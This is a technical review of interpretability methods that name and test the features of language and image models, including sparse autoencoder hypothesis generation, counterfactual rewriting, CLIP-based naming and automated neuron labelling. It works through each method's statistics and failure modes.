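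| Method | Clicks on headlines | Restaurant ratings | Party of speaker | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The joint regression favours varied lists, which suit a researcher looking for ideas. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC's list predicted the ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs' list (an $R^2$ of 0.78 against 0.76). But one of HypoGeniC's hypotheses, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", almost restates the rating, as "cars" restated "automobile" in the unfiltered image lists.

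A statistically significant hypothesis can still reflect a trivial difference. "Discusses economic growth" is on the list for Republican speeches, although the share of Republicans is only one percentage point higher among the speeches that fit it. A hypothesis can also be significant because GPT-4o-mini mislabels texts, since the same model helps to choose the labels and applies them to the held-out texts. If it labelled every favourable review "enthusiastic", the label would predict high ratings even if the reviews were not enthusiastic.

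Finding a real association also does not establish its cause. The significant concept most strongly associated with Republicans was "I ask unanimous consent", a standard phrase in Senate procedure. Republicans held the majority in that Congress (2005–07), so the phrase probably indicates which party controls the chamber. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this problem by letting researchers name background variables that feature selection must account for.

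The headlines are better evidence about causes, because the publisher randomly chose which of an article's headlines each reader saw. Differences in clicks therefore come from the headlines. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, and the experiment did not vary surprise alone.

### Correcting for many tests

Suppose none of 20 concepts has anything to do with clicks. With the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, each concept has a 5% chance of passing by luck. On average one will pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

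$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64 .$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues therefore required $p < 0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery in a dataset at or below $20 \times 0.0025 = 0.05$. A concept with a p-value of 0.01 would pass if tested alone, but not as one of 20.

The divisor is 20, even though the regression selected from thousands of features, because the selection used only training speeches and the test used new ones. If the researchers had selected and tested features on the same speeches, they would have needed to divide by 4,096, giving a threshold of about 0.00001.

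Bonferroni can discard real findings, so Zhong and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for their 21 discoveries. It is designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries among those accepted below a chosen level, here 10%. It sorts the p-values and compares the $i$-th smallest of $m$ with $0.10 \times i/m$. The twelfth smallest was 0.029, below its limit of 0.057. The thirteenth was 0.070, above its limit of 0.062, although Zhong and colleagues kept that discovery too. Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.0024 and kept seven.

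Such corrections matter more as the list of concepts grows. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends generating many hypotheses and testing them with formal methods suited to that scale. The corrections guard only against chance findings, so a concept that the annotating model misreads the same way every time can easily pass them.

### From the data to the classifier

*Position* (2025) distinguishes concepts that predict an outcome from concepts that are active inside a language model while it performs a task. A search for the first kind of concept can also use a model's outputs as data. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compared the outputs of several models and found that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. The comparison does not show what inside Grok 4 produces this habit.

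A similar limit applies if we search for concepts that predict a classifier's answers instead of the true labels. Imagine a classifier that calls a restaurant review negative exactly when it mentions rude staff:

| Review mentions | Number | Classified as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Rude staff and slow service | 30 | 30 |
| Rude staff only | 10 | 10 |
| Slow service only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

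The classifier labels 30 of the 40 reviews that mention slow service as negative (75%), but only 10 of the other 60 (17%). "Slow service" therefore has a separation of 0.58, and a search for predictive concepts could easily select it. Slow service may well lower the true ratings too. But the classifier doesn't use it, so deleting every mention of it would change none of the labels. A joint regression would reveal this if "rude staff" were also on the list of concepts, but not if the proposer had missed it.

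A more direct check uses counterfactual texts, which are copies of the original rewritten to change one concept. If we remove the comments about slow service from a review but keep those about rude staff, and the classifier gives the same answer, then the comments about slow service were not necessary for that answer.

### Chains of rewritten texts

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, automate this idea. They applied it to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS 20B, three language models used as classifiers. The models diagnosed migraine, sinusitis or influenza from 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, judged whether 2,096 film reviews were positive, and chose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit.

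The method first replaces the true labels with the model's predictions. In the paper's toy example, a "bright orange, mushy papaya" has the true label "tasty", but the model predicts "not tasty", so the rest of the analysis uses "not tasty". The model then receives small batches of texts, balanced across the predicted classes, and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes.

Next, for each concept, the model labels every text with the set of classes that the concept supports. For example, a headache might support migraine and sinusitis, and the set is empty if the text does not mention a headache. With three diseases, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible sets. The method keeps a concept only if it supports some but not all of the classes in more than $1/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of the texts, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes (a third of the texts for the diagnoses). All three models ended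 up with fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two of them added fatigue. These match the variables that generated the synthetic descriptions. The lists for the film reviews varied more, but each included "enjoyment", which is almost the same as the label.

From each original text, the method builds a chain of rewrites. In each of 11 rounds it goes through the concepts one by one, picks a class at random, and asks the model to make the concept support that class if it does not already, or to stop supporting it if it does. The model labels the new text, and the method accepts it if

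- the target concept changed as requested, and
- no more than $\epsilon$ other concepts changed, where $\epsilon$ is 1 or 2.

If a rewrite fails, the model can try up to five more times. An accepted text becomes the starting point for the next rewrite, so with five concepts, one original can yield up to 55 new texts. A causal discovery algorithm then uses the concept labels and predictions to draw a graph with arrows between concepts and from concepts to the prediction.

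No correct graph exists to compare the results with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested how well a simple regression could predict the prediction from the concepts with arrows to it. Each cell gives the accuracy with those concepts, followed by the average accuracy for other combinations of concepts.

| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Choosing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
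| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The graph's concepts predict better than the alternatives in every comparison, but this is weak evidence that the model uses them. The alternatives exclude every combination that contains all of the graph's concepts. If the graph has arrows from four concepts, many of the alternatives have only one or two, and they would predict less well for that reason alone. The concept labels also record which class each concept supports according to the model. This is a form of leakage, because a model that labels "enjoyment" as supporting "positive" has almost given its classification already.

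Another assumption behind the graph is that the text affects the prediction only through the listed concepts. This assumption often failed in the answer-choice task, where swapping the order of the two answers changed the models' choice in more than 30% of cases. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues present each pair in both orders to balance out this effect, but order is not one of the listed concepts, so the graph cannot include it as a reason for the choice.

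The most useful number would be how often the prediction changed when a single concept did. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do not report it, because they use the rewritten texts as extra data for the graph rather than as before-and-after pairs.

### Side effects of rewriting

Such pairs would also need care, because a rewrite can change more than the target concept. In one of the paper's examples, the model is supposed to remove light sensitivity from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", but its rewrite, "I feel a strong headache since this morning", also adds the time of onset. If the diagnosis changed, either edit could be the cause. The acceptance rule would not catch the addition, because onset is not on the list of concepts.

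The prompt for the diagnosis task has a similar problem. Its example answer adds a headache to a description of fatigue and nausea, but the new text mentions a throbbing pain on one side that "worsens with light exposure", and light sensitivity is a separate concept on every model's list. The text would still pass the rule, which allows at least one other concept to change.

In the restaurant example, suppose the rewriter removes slow service from the 30 reviews that mention both problems, but softens 12 of them so much that the complaint about rude staff disappears too. The classifier's answer changes for those 12, so slow service appears to matter 40% of the time when its true effect is zero. Comparing these rewrites with paraphrases that keep every listed concept might not help, because the rewriter may soften reviews only when it removes a complaint.

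A different model or a human reader could catch some of these changes, but this method uses the same model to classify the texts, propose the concepts, and write and judge the counterfactuals. If the model associates slow service with rudeness, it may remove both and then report that only one has changed. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest human audits or checking whether several models agree.

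### Verifying names in clinical trials

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested the concept names in a system that predicts from a clinical trial's registered plan whether the trial will finish or stop early. A language model named features from a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B. To test each name, the same model had to use it to make predictions about twelve held-out passages. Of 11,082 names, 1,772 passed.

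A name could pass with one mistake, or with two of the same kind. Of the 4,096 possible sets of answers, 43 meet that standard, so a name would pass by random guessing about 1% of the time. Roughly 116 names would then pass by chance, and perhaps twice as many because Shen tried two names per feature and kept the better one. Chance therefore explains some of the 1,772 names, but not most.

Shen then compared the learned features with single neurons and with random directions in the same activations. For each set, a regression selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and the language model gave them new names. The standard test used the passages that activate a feature most, and the harder test also included passages that activate it only weakly.

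| Prediction task | Features | Names verified, standard test | Names verified, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trial finishes | Learned features | 46% | 25% |
| | Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| | Random directions | 20% | 4% |
| Number of participants | Learned features | 38% | 16% |
| | Neurons | 18% | 7% |
| | Random directions | 16% | 7% |

Learned features are clearly easier to name than neurons or random directions, but the comparison is biased towards them because only they had already passed the first round of testing. Even so, three-quarters of the learned features' new names for the first task failed the harder test. A name that fits the strongest passages may not fit the rest, as in the example of ducks on water.

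Features also did not need good names to predict well. When predicting whether trials would finish, learned features reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 64.8% and random directions reached 62.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Random phrases gave a similar result for images.

Even a verified concept name can be matched to the wrong passage. For a study of rectal cancer, the system gave "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" as a reason to expect completion, but the passage it cited was "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

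The same study illustrates the difference between concepts that predict outcomes in the data and concepts that a model uses. Past trials that required histological confirmation of cancer stopped early more often than average. Without help, deepseek-v4-flash wrongly predicted that one such trial would be completed, reasoning that observational studies usually finish. When Shen's system supplied the associations from past trials, the model changed its answer. Across 250 trials, supplying these associations raised the model's balanced accuracy from 61.0% to 71.2%, and reversing the direction of each association lowered it to 42.8%. These results show that the model can use the concepts when they are supplied, but they are not evidence that it used them before.

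Shen also asked language models to quote the passages behind their own predictions, then deleted those passages and asked again. Deleting the quoted passages changed deepseek-v4-flash's predicted probability 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages did, and GPT-5.6-terra's 1.2 times as much. The ratio was 2.6 for the regression on named features, whose weights determine its prediction. In 37% of trials, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability without its quoted evidence. This may understate its reliance on the passages, because it answers in steps of five percentage points, which would hide small changes. Shen could not find between 16% and 19% of the two models' quotations in the trial plans, so the models could not have based their predictions on reading them there.

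## Finding visual features first and naming them afterwards

HypotheSAEs selects features of text before naming them, and Rao, Mahajan and colleagues had already used that order for images in *Discover-then-Name* (2024). They looked for features that CLIP itself computes and then gave each one a word, instead of asking a language model for concepts. This removes the proposal errors that come from inventing concepts without examining CLIP, but a real feature can still get the wrong name.

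### The nearest word

Rao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned pictures, without using the captions. In their main version, CLIP's image vectors have 1,024 entries and the autoencoder has 8,192 features. The autoencoder rebuilds an image vector $a$ by adding up fixed directions $p_c$, one for each feature $c$, multiplied by the features' activations $f_c$:

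$$a \approx \sum_c f_c\, p_c .$$

CLIP's text vectors lie in the same space, so one can compare each direction with words. The name of feature $c$ is the word

$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\big(p_c,\, T(v)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains the 20,000 most frequent English words and $T(v)$ is CLIP's text vector for the word $v$. If only feature $c$ were active, the rebuilt vector would point along $p_c$, so the name is the word that CLIP would match best to an image containing nothing but that feature. A linear layer then learns to predict classes from the named features. The same features serve for every dataset, so some may be irrelevant to a particular task.

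The naming formula returns a word for every feature, even when no word in its vocabulary fits. Two features were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the right phrase. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those kinds. Someone who saw only the names would think the features recognise cities.

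Twenty-two people also rated 15 features and nine single neurons, each shown through twelve of the pictures that activated it most. The features generally got better ratings than the neurons, both for showing a consistent concept and for having an accurate name. But features whose direction was far from any word often showed no common concept. The test used only pictures that caused strong activations, so it could not reveal whether a name was too broad.

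On ImageNet, a classifier built on the named features reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for a linear probe on the same CLIP model. This accuracy is not evidence that the names are correct, since bottlenecks built on random phrases also classified well.

An experiment with bird pictures is more informative because it used the names to change the classifier. In the training pictures, every landbird appeared over land and every waterbird over water. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier with five features per class, sorted the features by name into bird concepts ("sparrow", "gull") and others ("forest", "beach"), and removed the others. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds over water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds over land. Arbitrary names would be unlikely to have produced this improvement.

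The background still mattered. With only bird concepts left, the classifier recognised 91.4% of waterbirds over water, 20 points more than over land, possibly because the features named "gull" and "ducks" also respond to water. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their features probably inherit such correlations from CLIP and mention a "plane" feature that was active for an airport terminal.

The nearest word works less well as a name for specific features. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder with nested groups of features, where a small group must rebuild the vector alone and later features add detail. A later feature may then encode only what distinguishes a leatherback turtle from turtles in general. Suppose CLIP's text vectors were (1, 0) for "turtle", (0.8, 0.6) for "leatherback turtle" and (0, 1) for "leather", and the general feature had the direction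 (1, 0) and the specific one (0, 0.7). The nearest word to the specific feature would be "leather", but the sum of the two directions, (1, 0.7), would be closest to "leatherback turtle".

CFM therefore adds the directions of a feature's parents before looking up its name. A parent is a feature that is almost always active on the same patches as the more specific one. People's labels for the features were closer to CFM's names than to random names. This is a weak test, and Wittenmayer and colleagues say that naming still needs improvement.

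### Showing a model pictures with and without the feature

Many image encoders have no matching text encoder, so a feature can't be named by looking up the nearest word. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft Research had GPT-4.1 write the labels instead. They used computer-generated faces, tissue slides from head and neck cancers, and satellite pictures.

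For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, GPT-4.1 receives a set of pictures in which the feature is active and a set in which it is not, and names the one visual pattern that distinguishes them. The label is then evaluated in a prediction test on up to 100 active and 100 inactive held-out pictures, with GPT-4.1 also serving as the judge.

Meissen and colleagues report an $F_1$ score, out of 100, on which guessing gets about 50. Their figures for individual labels are consistent only if this score is an average over the answers "present" and "absent". A judge who always says "absent" would then get 33, so a very narrow label can score worse than guessing. For example, "Old Wooden Interior Background" scored 43, and its precision and recall imply that GPT-4.1 marked such a background as present in about a tenth of the active pictures and in none of the inactive ones.

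More examples improved the labels:

| Examples of each kind | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

When GPT-4.1 was given one face of each kind, its labels were no better than guessing. Two faces may differ in glasses, hair, age, expression and lighting, and a single pair gives no basis for choosing among these differences. Most of the improvement came with the first eight examples.

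#### Why the strongest examples mislead

Showing the pictures that activate a feature most helped on the faces, but not on the tissue or satellite pictures. On the faces, drawing examples from the top fifth of active pictures gave a score of 65.0, compared with 59.3 when only the weakest tenth was left out. On tissue, the best score (69.9) came from leaving out the weakest 40% and drawing at random from the rest, while using only the very strongest examples gave 63.6. The pattern was the same on the satellite pictures, where the best score was 71.2 and the strongest examples gave 65.0.

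Meissen and colleagues explain this with a feature for hypochromasia, or unusually pale staining, which may fire most strongly on empty slides because they are the palest of all. GPT-4.1 would then be given only blank pictures and label the feature "empty slide". If only five of the 100 active pictures in the test were blank, that label would score about 39, even though it fit every example GPT-4.1 was given. The strongest pictures also tend to resemble each other, which makes it hard to tell which of their shared properties the feature responds to. The computer-generated faces contain fewer such outliers, which may be why using strong examples caused no problem there.

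#### Choosing the inactive pictures

The inactive pictures can rule out properties that the active ones merely happen to share. Meissen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them:

| Inactive pictures | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Real pictures similar to the active ones | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

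Using random negatives works better than using none on face and satellite images. On tissue images the difference is only 0.6 points, and the researchers estimate that it would have to exceed 0.9 to be statistically significant.

The generated pairs are counterfactuals, two versions of a picture that should differ only in the feature. Let $z$ be the encoder's vector for a picture, $v$ the direction of the feature and $a(z) = \langle v, z\rangle$ its activation. To reach a chosen activation $a^*$, the method moves the vector to

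$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\|v\|^2}\,\big(a^* - a(z)\big).$$

The edited vector's inner product with $v$ is $a(z) + (a^* - a(z)) = a^*$, and the components orthogonal to $v$ stay the same. A diffusion model trained to generate images from such vectors then produces one version with a high activation and one with a low activation.

This works for glasses or a hat, which the generator can remove from a face without changing anything else. It is much less clear what a satellite picture of open water should look like without the water. The generator would have to replace almost the whole picture, and GPT-4.1 could mistake any of the other changes for the feature. Even on faces, the advantage of generated pairs depends on the model that writes the labels. With Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, random negatives scored 66.9 and generated pairs 64.7.

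The poor result for similar real pictures is surprising, since close comparisons should separate "duck" from "water". Meissen and colleagues conclude that real pictures differing in only one property are rare. The test may also contribute, because getting close cases right does little to raise a label's score if most of the inactive pictures are unlike the active ones.

#### Known concepts and wrong names

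To validate the score, Meissen and colleagues used 14 facial attributes with known names, such as "beard" and "sunglasses". They trained a linear classifier for each attribute, treated its direction as the feature, and had GPT-4.1 label it. The labels scored 85.2 with random negatives and 87.5 with generated pairs, while the true names scored 88.2. The true names scored below 100 because the directions do not track the attributes perfectly.

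The small gap hides some wrong labels. With random negatives, GPT-4.1 called "red lipstick" "Dark/Black Lipstick", and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". A label can score well if it usually applies to the same pictures as the right one, and Meissen and colleagues work out by how much. Suppose a feature tracks its true concept with an $F_1$ of $\phi$, and a share $c$ of the pictures with the true concept also fit the wrong label, and the reverse. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the wrong label scores about

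$$F_1 = c\,\phi .$$

For example, suppose 90% of pictures with water show ducks and 90% of pictures with ducks show water. If a feature tracks water with an $F_1$ of 0.95, the wrong label "duck" would score 0.86. A correct label for a slightly less reliable feature would score the same, so the score alone isn't enough to tell a wrong label from a correct one.

GPT-4.1 both writes labels and scores them. If it mistakes dark red lipstick for black when writing a label, it can repeat the mistake when scoring, and the score will not fall. GPT-4.1 scored Qwen3-VL's labels about as highly as its own, which is some reassurance, but it would still miss a mistake that both models make.

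Known attributes are also much easier to label than the features an autoencoder finds. Of the 512 features for faces, 281 scored below 75 with both random negatives and generated pairs. Since the same procedure scored above 85 on the known attributes, many of the low scores probably come from features that no short phrase describes. The successful labels include "Eyeglasses" (98.5) and "Tongue sticking out" (92.0). On tissue, "Blurred tissue architecture" scored 95, which is useful because blur is a fault in the slides, not a medical finding.

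Judging an autoencoder would take less work without testing its labels. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several label-free measures, such as how sparse the features are and how well they rebuild the original vectors, with a test based on predictions. In that test, a language model labels a feature from captions of image patches, then uses the label to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The label-free measures did not correlate with the prediction test or with one another.

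In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features to concepts that people had annotated, then changed those attributes in the input. They found that a larger dictionary can make the features respond less well to the matching changes. Larger dictionaries are therefore not a simple remedy either, although Rao and colleagues hoped that a much bigger autoencoder would find finer concepts, such as the body parts of birds.

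### Fixing the names and learning the directions

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, July 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which again starts with names but takes the directions from the classifier it explains. For each class, GPT-4o-mini writes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To locate a phrase, LAD draws a small red circle on the picture, records CLIP's score for the phrase, and repeats this at each point of a grid. The scores form a coarse map of where CLIP finds the concept.

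LAD stacks the maps for many pictures into a matrix $S$, with a row for each location and a column for each phrase. Another matrix, $\bar A$, holds the classifier's activations at the same locations. Keeping $S$ fixed, LAD looks for the matrix $W$, with no negative entries, that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\bar A - S W^\top\big\|_F^2 ,$$

which is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each column of $W$ is a direction in the classifier's activations and carries the name of the corresponding phrase. To explain a new picture, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and estimates how much of each direction is present at each location. The classifier itself stays unchanged.

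A fixed name can still be wrong. If CLIP's map for "pointy ears" covers the cat's whole head, LAD will learn a direction for heads and label it "pointy ears". The cat pictures with hidden tails make this a realistic worry. Fitting the activations can reduce the weight of a phrase that matches nothing in the classifier, but it cannot rename a mislabeled direction.

Akash and colleagues tested the directions by deleting the most important ones from the activations and measuring how much the classifier's performance fell. A higher deletion score means the classifier's decisions depended more on the deleted directions. The table compares LAD with FACE and CRAFT, which find directions but don't name them.

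| Pictures | LAD | FACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | 0.880 | 0.919 | 0.828 |
| Retinas | 0.954 | 0.863 | 0.850 |
| Skin lesions | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.366 |

These are good results for a method restricted to 25 phrases per class. But FACE scores higher on ImageNet without using any words, so a high deletion score isn't evidence that the names are correct. Deletion can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in the classifier's training.

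When Akash and colleagues let the method learn $S$ as well, instead of fixing it to CLIP's maps, the ImageNet score fell to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. This is plausible, but the change also gave the method much more freedom to fit the activations. Repeating the experiment with fixed maps for unrelated phrases would show how much of the benefit comes from the meaning of the words.

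The score on skin lesions was low because concepts such as "irregular shape" mostly fell on the edge of the lesion and the skin around it, so deleting them left the pattern inside the lesion intact. Akash and colleagues advise against reading these explanations as complete clinical reasoning.

LAD scored even lower on a vision transformer, with a deletion score of 0.02, but that score is not comparable with the others because this classifier predicts from the class token, which the deletion did not alter. The maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. GPT-4o-mini had proposed "cold blooded" even though it is not a visible trait, so no region of a photograph could have been right for it.

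### Describing the bias of a dataset

Named features can also describe a collection of pictures instead of a classifier. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses them to find properties that appear unusually often with a class. About 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on a beach and only 15% are under water, so a classifier trained on these pictures may rely on sand to recognize the turtles.

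ConceptScope trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for image patches and keeps 3,103 of its 32,768 features, leaving out those that activate too weakly or too often. GPT-4o names each remaining feature from the five images that activate it most, with the regions that don't activate it masked. Naming all of them cost about seven dollars.

To decide whether a feature belongs to a class, ConceptScope compares CLIP's score for the class name on three versions of a picture: the original, one with the feature's region hidden, and one showing only that region. For a freight car, the scores were 0.25 for the original, 0.20 with the "freight train" region hidden and 0.27 with only that region visible. The alignment score is the average of two ratios,

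$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.25}{0.20} + \frac{0.27}{0.25}\right) = 1.17 .$$

Hiding the railway tracks barely changed the score, and showing only the tracks lowered it, so the tracks had lower alignment. ConceptScope treats features with high alignment as part of the class and the rest as context. A context feature counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the average for context features.

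The method did well on datasets with known biases. On NICO++, where each class comes with a typical background, 73% to 74% of the pictures ConceptScope retrieved for a bias showed that bias, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. It also found associations that nobody had annotated, such as between bridegrooms and East Asian settings, and between ice rinks and New York City.

None of these steps uses GPT-4o's names, so a wrong name cannot change which features count as biases, but it can still mislead readers. Choi and Lim checked the names by having another model, LLaVA-NeXT, label the same pictures, and found an average similarity of 0.75 between the two sets of labels in CLIP's text space. "Vehicles" and "convertible cars" score 0.76, so two labels can be this similar and still differ considerably in meaning. Both models also saw only the strongest examples, and could have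 made the same mistake. If the "New York City" feature responds to tall buildings, trying to correct the bias by adding pictures of ice rinks in Chicago, which also show tall buildings, would make it worse.

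## Language models labelling the features of language models

A language model can name another language model's features from the inputs that activate each feature most, much as GPT-4o named ConceptScope's visual features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) also automated the testing of names. They labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and later work on sparse autoencoders adopted their procedure.

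### The explain-and-score loop

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on a large collection of texts and recorded each neuron's activation at every token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-4 then received the texts that activate a neuron most and wrote a short label. In a separate step, GPT-4 acted as a simulator. It saw only the label and a test text, and estimated the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations $a_{st}$ and the simulated ones $\hat a_{st}$, over all tokens $t$ of all test texts $s$:

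$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

Suppose a neuron responds to water and the test text is "The duck crossed the pond".

| Activation | The | duck | crossed | the | pond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated from the label "water" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
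| Simulated from the label "duck" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The label "water" scores 0.97 and "duck" scores 0. Most neurons rarely fire strongly, so a few random texts would give the simulator little to predict. The usual test set therefore combines five of the texts that activate the neuron most with five random ones.

More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's post of the same name. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10 and notes that scores fell sharply when the model being explained was larger.

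Even a perfect correlation would leave open what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the label would be the same. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a second score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

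$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{JSD}(\text{output with simulated activations},\ \text{original output})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{JSD}(\text{output with the neuron's mean activation},\ \text{original output})\big]} .$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two probability distributions over the next token. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. The score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation.

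### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation needs an estimate for every token, which becomes costly for dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* replaced the estimates with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a label and a text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label. Both can use balanced accuracy as the score:

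$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{positive item}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{negative item})\big).$$

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.5. One that accepts 90% of the positive items and rejects 70% of the negative ones gets 0.80.

Detection and fuzzing use the same formula, but they expose different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "bank" only in texts about money, and its label is "the word 'bank'". Fuzzing will rarely reveal that the label is too broad, because the correctly marked word is always "bank". Detection can reveal it if the test includes a text about a river bank.

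Using Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 texts each would cost an estimated $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes OpenAI's simulation and the newer system from the research group EleutherAI as dominant in current practice. Researchers often use their scores to decide whether labels are correct. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its labels are faithful.

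Lamsiyah and colleagues count correct predictions on unseen texts as only moderate evidence for a label. Stronger evidence requires difficult negative examples and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Labels often don't make that distinction. McCann examined 722 features that people had annotated and found that 101 of them had the label "plural nouns".

### High scores and wrong labels

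Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, then checked whether the neuron fired on those words. They also searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them.

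The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in a test sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels were still far from arbitrary, with an average $F_1$ score of 0.56, compared with 0 for randomly assigned labels.

The simulation scores missed these errors because of how the test texts were chosen. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong, but the simulator can be caught out only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all texts contains it, the chance of that is

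$$1 - (1-p)^5 ,$$

which is about 0.5% when $p$ is one in a thousand. The label will almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This probably lowers recall, because GPT-4 wrote the labels from the strongest activations and may have left out what causes weak ones. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a label's $F_1$ and its simulation score. But all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so a label with a score of 0.9 could still be better than one with a score of 0.1.

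Some labels are too vague to test properly. For example, it is unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to".

#### Do the neurons do what their labels suggest?

Huang and colleagues tested the labels causally by copying neuron activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another. Suppose GPT-2 XL is completing "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

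The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough, so they changed groups of neurons. On most tasks, choosing the group by GPT-4's labels and scores worked about as well as choosing at random, though the labels helped a little with numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better, so neurons with the right effect existed but were not found using the labels. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

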